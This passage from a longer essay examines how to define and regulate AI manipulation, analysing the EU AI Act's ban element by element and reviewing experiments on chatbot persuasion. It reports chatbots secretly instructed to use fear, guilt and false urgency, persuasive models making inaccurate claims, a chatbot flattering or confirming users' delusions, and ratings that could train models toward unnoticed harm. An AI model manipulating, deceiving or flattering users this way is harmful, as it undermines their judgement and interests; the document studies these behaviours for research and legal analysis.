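The doctor has manipulated his patient, and this seems wrong even though it probably saved the patient's life. If manipulation required actual harm, this would not be manipulation. Requiring *likely* harm would also exclude the case, since the doctor had every reason to expect the trick to help. Barnhill's weaker condition gives the right result, because making decisions out of unfounded terror is typically bad for people.

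Deceiving someone about his own body could be counted as a harm in itself, in which case the doctor did harm his patient. El-Sayed and colleagues call this process harm, and on their view every manipulated person suffers it, so the condition excludes nothing if process harm is enough to satisfy it.

Harm also fails to fully explain why manipulation is wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that pointing out the benefits of paternalistic nudges does not settle the debate about them. It adds that few, if any, philosophers hold that manipulation is wrong only when and because it harms the target. More plausibly, harming the target makes manipulation worse.

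A legislator can accept all this and still require harm, since a law does not have to prohibit everything that is manipulative or wrong.

### The European ban, element by element

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act applies to companies that market AI systems and to organisations that use them. Its ban has five elements, and a practice is illegal under it only if all of them are present:

1. The system uses a subliminal, "purposefully manipulative" or deceptive technique.
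2. The technique has the objective or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour.
3. It does this by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
4. They therefore take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
5. This causes significant harm to them or to other people, or is reasonably likely to.

The Act does not define any of the three techniques. The European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* (February 2025) fill some of the gaps. The guidelines are not binding, according to BioDiritto's *Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), and the Commission may revise them.

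Subliminal techniques include flashing the words "Drink Coke" on a cinema screen. The European Commission also lists misdirection, where a system draws people's attention to one thing so that they miss another. It describes purposefully manipulative techniques as those that are designed to, or "objectively aim" to, influence people in a way that undermines their autonomy, typically by exploiting biases or vulnerabilities. Despite the word "purposefully", no human has to intend this. A system may have picked up the technique from its training data, or learned it because people gave it good ratings. A chatbot that learns to flatter deluded users could therefore count as using such a technique. The technique does not have to be hidden either, since the ban also covers influence that people notice but cannot resist.

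The Commission does not count a system's manipulative behaviour as a purposefully manipulative technique if the behaviour is "merely incidental" and the company took appropriate measures against any likely significant harm. This is close to the suggestion that software is manipulative when its designer did not take enough care. It also means that the first element depends on more than what the software does to its users.

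The second element requires either an objective or an effect. The objective may belong to the company or to the system itself. Without such an objective, an effect is enough, and the Commission says the effect need not have occurred yet if the system is capable of producing it. In the Commission's example, a company builds a chatbot to help people live healthily, but the chatbot exploits some users' vulnerabilities and urges them to exercise without rest or water. If users can be expected to follow this advice and suffer heart attacks, and the company has not taken suitable precautions, the ban applies even though the company meant well.

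For the third element, the European Commission says that an informed decision requires understanding the options, their risks and benefits, and how the AI system might affect one's own behaviour. An "appreciable" impairment is a substantial one. As the example of the borrower and her assistant showed, judging impairment also requires a baseline for the person's ability. The Commission takes its baseline from consumer law, which uses an average consumer who is reasonably well informed and observant. Authorities should normally ask how the technique would affect an average member of the targeted group, but if the system tailors its influence to individuals, they may consider a particular person instead. This baseline is vague, but it doesn't require ideal rationality.

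The fourth element compares what the person did with what he would have done without the technique. This excludes some real manipulation. If someone was going to buy a Coke anyway, the subliminal message did not change his decision. The Commission softens this requirement by again accepting a likely effect in place of an actual one, so a company could not escape the rule merely because some of the audience already planned to buy the drink.

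Significant harm can be physical, psychological or financial. The Commission suggests considering how severe and lasting it is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. Bruises and temporary discomfort usually fall below the threshold, whereas serious injury or suicide is well above it. The Act covers more than Barnhill's condition does in one respect, because the harm may fall on someone other than the person whose decision the system distorted. A chatbot that appealed to a brother's greed could in principle fall under the ban because of the harm to his sister.

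Since the Commission published its guidelines, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) has added two bans to Article 5 of the Act, one on AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent and one on those that generate child sexual abuse material. Both will apply from 2 December 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026). The online guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* notes that the regulation rolled back nothing already in force, so the ban on manipulation remains. National market surveillance authorities enforce it and can fine a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Because the fines are so large, the Commission wants authorities to interpret the bans narrowly.

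### Lawful persuasion

The European Commission distinguishes manipulation from lawful persuasion mainly by transparency and respect for autonomy. A persuasive system may appeal to emotions as well as to reason, but it should explain what it is trying to do, give accurate information and leave people able to judge for themselves. The Commission therefore does not adopt the strict bypassing criterion, which counts all influence other than argument as manipulation. Nor does it consider advertising, including personalised advertising, manipulative in itself.

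The Commission illustrates the difference with two systems that read customers' emotions. One does so with their knowledge, to give them better support, which is persuasion. The other does so secretly and offers them more expensive products when they are most likely to buy. This is manipulation, although the customers might find it hard to say which purchases it affected.

Consent can also make a difference. According to the Commission, an app that teaches languages by subliminal techniques is not manipulative if it discloses them and its users freely consent. This is sensible, but a definition based only on bypassing would count the app as manipulative.

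The Commission's further suggestion that persuasion benefits both parties is less helpful. A charity that gives you excellent reasons to donate leaves you with less money, and a sound argument may persuade you to resign from a job you enjoy, but neither is manipulation. However, the Commission says only that manipulation *often* benefits the manipulator at the target's expense, so it need not treat shared benefit as a strict test.

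The Commission gives the example of a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to get people to stop smoking. It lists this chatbot among manipulative, deceptive and exploitative systems that are unlikely to cause significant harm. Users may feel some stress, but the benefits to their health outweigh it, so the ban does not apply. The ban presumably would not apply to a chatbot that played the doctor's trick with the clear scan either. Philosophers use such cases as counterexamples to definitions of manipulation that require harm. The Commission can agree with them, because the law bans only harmful manipulation.

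### Three cases under the Act

The smoking warning, the trusted doctor and the "watch next" prompt show how much each element narrows the definition. The Act covers only AI systems, so suppose that software chooses which picture of diseased lungs each smoker sees, and that the trusted doctor is a medical chatbot that honestly recommends a suitable drug.

| Element | Smoking warning | Medical chatbot | "Watch next" prompt |
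|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited kind of technique | Probably not | No | Possibly |
| Objective or effect of distorting behaviour | Probably not | No | Possibly |
| Appreciably impaired decision | Not if the fear fits the risk | No | Sometimes |
| Decision not otherwise taken | Yes, if the smoker quits | Yes | Yes, if the viewer would have stopped |
| Significant harm | No | No | Rarely |

The warning and the chatbot both change what people do, so a test based only on changed behaviour would count them as manipulation. The Act excludes them on several grounds, which makes their exclusion fairly secure. Even if a picture chosen to disgust a particular smoker did exploit a psychological vulnerability, the Act would cover it only if it also impaired his decision and did him significant harm.

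If the chatbot recommends the drug to earn a commission and conceals this, it may be using a deceptive technique, and the patient would probably have decided differently had she known. But if the drug is harmless and costs €10 more than an equally good one, the harm is not significant, so her complaint is legitimate but does not fall under Article 5(1)(a).

The "watch next" prompt is the only one of the three that might satisfy every element, and it does not matter that no human selected it. A five-second countdown could count as purposefully manipulative if it exploits viewers' tendency to let things continue, though an open countdown with an obvious stop button might not. Watching one more video is hardly a significant harm, but the European Commission mentions addictive design that leads to anxiety, depression and insomnia. The ban might therefore cover a service that reliably keeps people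 up at night for months, but not one that occasionally takes up half an hour of their time. Children have additional protection under Article 5(1)(b), which prohibits the harmful exploitation of vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. That provision does not require proof that the system impaired an informed decision.

### Does the Act define manipulation by its outcomes?

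Akbulut and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, write that rules such as the AI Act define harmful manipulation "primarily via harmful outcomes". This is true in that many cases depend on the harm clause. The quit-smoking chatbot uses a prohibited kind of technique and changes people's behaviour, but the ban does not cover it, because it does them no significant harm.

However, harm without a prohibited technique is not enough. Suppose a chatbot tells someone the wrong dose of a medicine because of a random error, and he becomes seriously ill. The outcome is as bad as if the chatbot had tricked him. Still, the European Commission says that a system which incidentally produces false information may not be using a deceptive technique, particularly if the company has warned users, added safeguards and kept the system out of sensitive fields such as health. The Act can thus distinguish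 trickery from error, which a pure outcome criterion could not do for Bianca. Akbulut and colleagues' summary of Article 5 makes this harder to see because it leaves out manipulative and deceptive techniques, mentioning only subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities.

The Act's ban requires a suspect process, an impaired decision and a harmful result. Because all three are necessary, the Commission's statement that the ban focuses primarily on the nature of the technique is also a little misleading. The technique element isn't independent of effects either, since the Commission describes deceptive techniques partly by their "objective or the effect" of deceiving people.

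Akbulut and colleagues have a good practical reason to study the process separately. Before a company releases a model, evaluators can observe what it does, but not what will happen to its users. The words "reasonably likely" allow authorities to act before anyone suffers harm, but the authorities still need grounds for thinking that a particular technique will lead to harm.

### A legal right without an exact definition

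In his 2025 book, Sunstein proposes a legal right against manipulation. Judging by his summary of the book, he now requires trickery, whereas in 2016 it was enough that an influence left too little room for deliberation. The change probably excludes the smoking warning, but the frowning doctor would still count as manipulative.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sunstein applies his proposal to artificial intelligence, deepfakes, nudges, social pressure and "sludge", deliberately making something more difficult than necessary in order to discourage people from doing it. Some of these fit the word "trickery" better than others. A cancellation form may disclose that it has thirty questions, and friends who press someone to smoke often do so openly.

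Sunstein can tolerate this because his approximate definition only has to pick out the forms of manipulation that governments should regulate. Philosophers have to decide whether a mother's sigh is manipulative, because a theory that misclassifies it is wrong to that extent. Legislators can ignore this case because the state shouldn't regulate it. They need a definition that works for hidden fees and fake countdown timers, and they may never have to decide the cases on which theories of manipulation disagree.

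This is persuasive as long as the approximation fails mostly in cases that the law would leave alone. It is less reassuring for a company that faces a fine of 7% of its turnover and can't tell whether its countdown timer counts as manipulative. A harm threshold makes the vagueness easier to accept, because a court that reads "manipulative" slightly too broadly still won't punish a company for a charming chatbot that causes no serious harm.

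A right against manipulation could protect the frowning doctor's patient even though the patient benefited, because Sunstein's original objections included disrespect for people's autonomy and dignity, but a ban with a harm threshold would not protect him. Whether the law should protect him is debatable, but he could reasonably want the doctor to stop doing this to other people.

### Small harms to many people

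A high threshold for harm also excludes manipulation that harms each person only slightly. Suppose a shopping assistant falsely tells ten million customers that an offer ends in two minutes, and each spends €3 more than they otherwise would have, for a total loss of €30 million. A fraudulent investment chatbot that takes €30,000 from each of a thousand people causes the same total loss, but only the chatbot clearly does significant harm to any individual.

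The European Commission says the number of people affected is relevant to whether harm is significant. But it also says that the effects on individuals should always be "material and significant in each case". If so, no number of €3 losses amounts to significant harm. The customers may still have a remedy, because European consumer law prohibits misleading commercial practices without requiring significant harm.

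Consumer law does not help when people are not buying anything. For example, a chatbot could use misleading framing to make a million voters slightly more hostile to a minority. None of the voters might lose money or become ill, and most would have voted the same way anyway. The minority may eventually suffer a great deal, and the Act does count harm to other people and groups. But someone would have to show that the chatbot plausibly caused the change in behaviour that led to the harm, which is difficult when the effect on each voter is small.

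Akbulut and colleagues are aware of this problem. One of their two main reasons for studying outcomes well below the legal threshold is that low-level harm to individuals may add up to large-scale harm to society. The other is that it would be unethical to inflict significant harm on participants in an experiment. Researchers could therefore study the kind of harm that the Act requires only among people who had already suffered it.

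## What experiments on AI persuasion show about outcome measures

Experiments on AI persuasion measure effects such as a changed opinion or a donation of a few pence, which are much smaller than the harm that the AI Act requires. The size of an effect does not reveal how the chatbot produced it, so these measurements are not enough to identify manipulation. For that, researchers would need some way to measure damage to people's judgement directly.

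### Effect size and manipulative tactics

Akbulut and colleagues measured both a chatbot's tactics and their effects in nine experiments with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India. The chatbot ran on Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Participants were considering a public policy, an investment or a health supplement.

Participants first gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100. About a third then read flip cards that favoured one side. The others talked to the chatbot, which had hidden instructions to argue for one side. Under *explicit steering*, the instructions also listed particular manipulative tactics to use. Under *non-explicit steering*, they contained only the goal and a ban on deceiving anyone or inventing misinformation. Afterwards, participants gave their view again and decided whether to act on it, for instance by signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus for a trial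 of the supplement. The funds, supplements and campaign groups were fictitious.

The study distinguishes *propensity*, how often a model uses manipulative tactics, from *efficacy*, how far people's beliefs or behaviour change after talking to it. To measure propensity, Akbulut and colleagues had another language model search the public policy conversations for eight manipulative cues:

- appeals to fear, which exaggerate real dangers or invent new ones
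- appeals to guilt, which make people feel that they have acted wrongly or would do so by not acting
- othering and maligning, which attribute bad qualities to an out-group or blame it unfairly
- casting doubt on a person's environment, such as the news media or the people around them
- casting doubt on a person's own perception or memory
- false promises of a reward
- pressure to conform to a group or to society
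- false urgency or scarcity

At least one cue appeared in 30.3% of the chatbot's responses under explicit steering and in 8.8% under non-explicit steering. The table shows how many of the participants who initially leaned the other way changed sides. The percentages were calculated from the study's results.

| Domain | Flip cards | Chatbot, non-explicit steering | Chatbot, explicit steering |
|---|---|---|---|
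| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

In the policy conversations, the chatbot used cues more than three times as often when it was instructed to manipulate, but it changed hardly any more minds. The difference in minds changed between explicit and non-explicit steering was not statistically significant in policy or finance. Willingness to sign petitions was also similar, at about 40% of participants under explicit steering and 39% under non-explicit steering.

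The tactics may still have had some effect. Explicit steering changed significantly more minds about supplements and more often strengthened participants' existing views about investments. But Akbulut and colleagues counted cues only in the policy conversations, so it is unclear how much more often the chatbot used them in the other two domains.

How effective the chatbot appears also depends on what it is compared with. In the health experiments, the flip cards were presented as reviews from a focus group, and they did at least as well as the chatbot under non-explicit steering. The chatbot would have looked more effective against less engaging cards. In finance, where the chatbot was most effective, Akbulut and colleagues suggest that conversation may have helped participants engage with the technical details. If so, part of the study's largest effect came from people understanding their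 choice better.

Results also varied by country. Participants in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. In the policy and health experiments, participants in India were more likely to sign up for something or give up money, even though the conversations and cards strengthened their beliefs less often. This is a problem for anyone who wants a single outcome measure, because where influence appears greatest depends on whether beliefs or behaviour are measured.

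In the corrected version of their analysis, which fixes a data-filtering error, Akbulut and colleagues found that participants were less likely to move towards the chatbot's position in conversations that contained appeals to fear or guilt. Maligning other people and casting doubt on the environment were associated with more belief change. These correlations don't show that appeals to fear and guilt backfire, because the chatbot may have appealed to guilt when participants were already resisting its position.

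Akbulut and colleagues use the term *persuasive* efficacy because honest arguments can also change minds, and their design can't separate the effect of honest arguments from the effect of manipulation. Every participant who used the chatbot talked to one with a hidden goal, so no group used one that argued openly or simply helped them decide. The researchers did generate conversations in which the chatbot simply helped, but only with simulated participants, who had no real decision to get wrong.

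### The trouble with counting cues

If effects don't reveal manipulation, researchers could count manipulative cues instead, which is roughly what propensity measures do. This doesn't require anyone to be harmed first, but some of the cues also occur in good advice.

The definition of an appeal to fear excludes warranted fear, because it requires the danger to be exaggerated or invented. But a reader who looks only for alarming language will count warranted fear as well. The definition of an appeal to guilt has no such exception, so it would cover the father who tells his daughter that embezzling money was wrong. Similarly, a chatbot that warns someone about a website selling miracle cures is casting doubt on their sources of information, but it is probably right to do so.

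The language model that counted the cues agreed with experts about 95% of the time on clear examples. On a set of harder cases, it matched human judgements only 57% of the time, and people disagreed with about three in ten of the cues it identified. The human judgements weren't a very firm standard either. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, agreement between experts and the language model was 0.15, and agreement between experts and ordinary people was slightly below zero. Better software may not solve the problem, because people don't agree on what it should look for.

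Cue counts can also underestimate manipulation. None of the eight cues covers withholding relevant evidence, which is how Anna manipulates Bob in Breakey's example about abortion. Under non-explicit steering, more than nine in ten responses contained no cue, but all of them came from a chatbot secretly working for one side. Participants generally didn't seem to suspect this. Those in the finance experiment gave an average answer of 3.8, where 5 meant strong agreement, when asked whether the chatbot's main priority was to help them make the best decision for themselves. On the hidden-influence view, much of this would be manipulation even if every sentence the chatbot wrote was polite and true.

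### Persuasion by facts

A chatbot that changes minds by presenting facts seems to be persuading people rationally, and this works very well. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 language models on 76,977 people in the UK, across 707 political issues. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.3 percentage points compared with a control group. Telling them to concentrate on facts and evidence raised this to 10.6 points, more than any other strategy tested. Reframing an issue around the listener's moral values did worse than the basic instruction, and tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a point on average.

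Election experiments show a similar pattern. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned people in the US, Canada and Poland to talk to a chatbot that supported one of the two leading candidates. The conversations changed preferences more than video advertisements usually do. The chatbots mostly used relevant facts and evidence, not sophisticated psychological techniques. Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai note in a commentary, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, that the effect was strongest among people who initially opposed the candidate and in conversations about policy rather than personality.

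Participants also knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025). In the DeepMind study, by contrast, the chatbot hid its aim. The experiments are therefore a better model of open political advocacy, but a poor guide to what happens when voters don't know that a chatbot has taken a side.

The chatbots' factual claims were not always accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 claims and rated 81% of them as accurate. When they told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to concentrate on information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Training that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. In all three countries that Lin and colleagues studied, chatbots supporting right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims than those supporting their opponents.

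The falsehoods were probably a by-product of the attempt to persuade, not the reason it worked. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use fabricated information, it made slightly more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain also says that neither study claims inaccurate information is more persuasive. Still, if false claims persuade people about as well as true ones, it is doubtful that those people are following the evidence closely.

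### Why many claims persuade

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared the persuasiveness of AI systems with that of members of the public, elite debaters and professional canvassers. Across four experiments, which included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, the AI systems were more persuasive than every group. They beat the debaters, who included four world champions, by 4.6 percentage points.

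Much of the advantage seems to have come from how fast the systems wrote. Their replies averaged 294 words and began almost immediately, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited an AI system to roughly human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and was only as persuasive as coached debaters. A persuader's effect can therefore shrink considerably just because it writes less, even if it is no more honest.

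According to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, the AI researcher Jillian Fisher considers it an open question why facts make chatbots, but not humans, more persuasive. The 2026 experiments suggest that chatbots and humans differ less than this implies, because the number of claims also predicted how persuasive different groups of humans were.

Hackenburg and colleagues offer three possible explanations for why the number of claims matters. Each claim may add a little to the case. A longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that convinces a particular listener. Or listeners may treat the length of the list as a sign that the case is strong, without paying much attention to the claims themselves.

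In the first two explanations, people respond to the content of the arguments, so the influence doesn't bypass their deliberation. The third is closer to the photocopier queue, where people let someone go first because his request contained the word "because". The data fit all three explanations, so we can't tell from the experiments whether the chatbots persuaded people by giving them reasons or by overwhelming them.

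The results do show that listeners were bad at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with how strongly people felt their partner had lied or made things up. People's sense of having learned a lot was also as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. Whether this counts as harm to their agency depends, as it does for Bianca, on whether the relevant reasons are those given by their evidence or those given by the facts.

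Behaviour is no easier to interpret than belief. In the last of the four experiments, participants could donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI system or a professional canvasser. Those who talked to the AI gave 14.7p more on average. If participants' interests are measured only in money, the AI did more harm than the canvassers. But the AI had instructions to explain concretely what donations achieve, and an accurate explanation of that is a good reason to donate.

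### Lasting effects

The AI's effect might fade quickly if people had accepted its claims without thinking. Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants five to ten months after the political conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9, while the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to an undetectable 0.4. The AI's effect therefore faded no faster than the humans', though very little of either was left. About four and a half months after the fundraising conversations, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about whether to donate.

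A lasting change in belief isn't necessarily a reasonable one. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported that conversations with AI can lead people to give up conspiracy beliefs. In a 2026 paper, Costello and other colleagues reported that language models can also effectively convince people to believe conspiracies. A measure of how far beliefs moved, or for how long, could give both kinds of conversation the same score.

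Someone might abandon a conspiracy theory because a chatbot explained where the evidence was weak, or because it wore them down with many claims they couldn't check. To tell which, researchers could test whether the person had become better at judging a theory the chatbot never mentioned.

### Distorted beliefs in real conversations

Experiments usually last a few minutes and involve strangers paid to take part. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) instead examined 1.5 million ordinary conversations with Claude, the chatbot made by Anthropic, which employs two of the researchers. They used language models to classify the conversations without reading users' private messages themselves.

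Sharma and colleagues looked for *situational disempowerment*, which occurs when someone's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements don't reflect their own values, or their actions don't fit those values. This is close to the agency-harm criterion, but their definition explicitly concerns outcomes rather than capacities, so people can be disempowered on one occasion and still be able to judge well on others. Losing a skill is also not necessarily disempowering, since someone who can no longer navigate by the stars because she has GPS still gets where she wants to go.

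Since a person's values are rarely clear from a transcript, the researchers mainly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. Severe potential for distorted beliefs, which includes the chatbot confirming a delusion, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. They also looked for actual harm, and found signs that users had adopted distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and had acted against their own values in 0.018%. Some regretted sending partners or relatives messages that the chatbot had drafted, saying things like "it wasn't me".

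The potential for disempowerment would be much too broad as a definition of manipulation. Sharma and colleagues give the example of a doctor, who could disempower her patients because she controls their access to medicines and shapes how they understand their health, but a good doctor doesn't do so. The measure of actual harm avoids this problem, but it misses people who never realise that anything went wrong, or who realise it later and don't return to tell the chatbot. Sharma and colleagues therefore think the true rate is probably higher than the measured one.

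User approval doesn't help to find these people. Users gave a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, and to those in which they had apparently adopted false beliefs. Ratings were well below average where users had acted against their values, probably because many of them had noticed and regretted it. A company that looked only at ratings might therefore learn to increase unnoticed harm while avoiding the kind that users recognize.

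The study also can't show what caused the distortion. Users often looked for confirmation of beliefs they already had, and some would have found it elsewhere without the chatbot. The study analysed each conversation separately, so it could easily miss users gradually losing confidence in their own judgement over several months. To detect that, researchers would have to follow the same people over time and test how well they decide without help.

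### An experiment to separate the criteria

An experiment could distinguish better reasoning from a mere push in one direction by varying the facts as well as the persuasion. Suppose participants choose between two electricity tariffs, A and B, and all want the cheaper one. Tariff A is cheaper for half of them and tariff B for the other half, depending on how much electricity they use. One group chooses alone. A second talks to an assistant that always promotes tariff A, using true and relevant facts. A third talks to an assistant that promotes tariff A with a false countdown. The results might look like this:

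| Group | Choose A when A is cheaper | Choose A when B is cheaper | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 60% | 40% | 50% | 20 points |
| Facts | 90% | 60% | 75% | 30 points |
| Countdown | 80% | 70% | 75% | 10 points |

Both assistants raise the average share choosing tariff A by 25 points, so they have the same persuasive efficacy. The gap measures how much people's choices depend on which tariff is cheaper. It grows when people hear the facts and shrinks when they see the countdown. Only the countdown is therefore manipulative on the agency-harm criterion, at least when the baseline is people choosing alone.

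A test based on harm to interests gives a different result if we apply it separately to the people for whom tariff B is cheaper. Both assistants lead more of them to choose the tariff that is more expensive for them, so both do harm. Breakey might also count the first assistant as manipulative if it knowingly withheld facts that favoured tariff B, even though it made people more responsive to price overall.

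To test for bypassing, the researchers could ask half of each group to remember a long number during the conversation, leaving them less attention for weighing arguments. If the countdown works just as well on these participants as on the others, it probably doesn't depend on much deliberation. If the facts also work just as well, participants may have been impressed by how many facts they were given rather than by their content.

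A month later, everyone would choose between new tariffs without help. We could then compare people who had used an assistant with the group that chose alone from the start, whereas we could compare the borrower only with her own past. This would show whether the first assistant had damaged its users' later judgement, even though its facts helped them at the time.

The experiment could also include two assistants that send the same messages, one choosing them to sell tariff A and the other to help people understand their options. The indifference criterion may count only the first as manipulative, but no measurement of the participants could distinguish the two, since all participants see the same messages. Researchers would have to examine the assistants instead, for example by making the honest message less profitable and seeing which assistant stops sending it.
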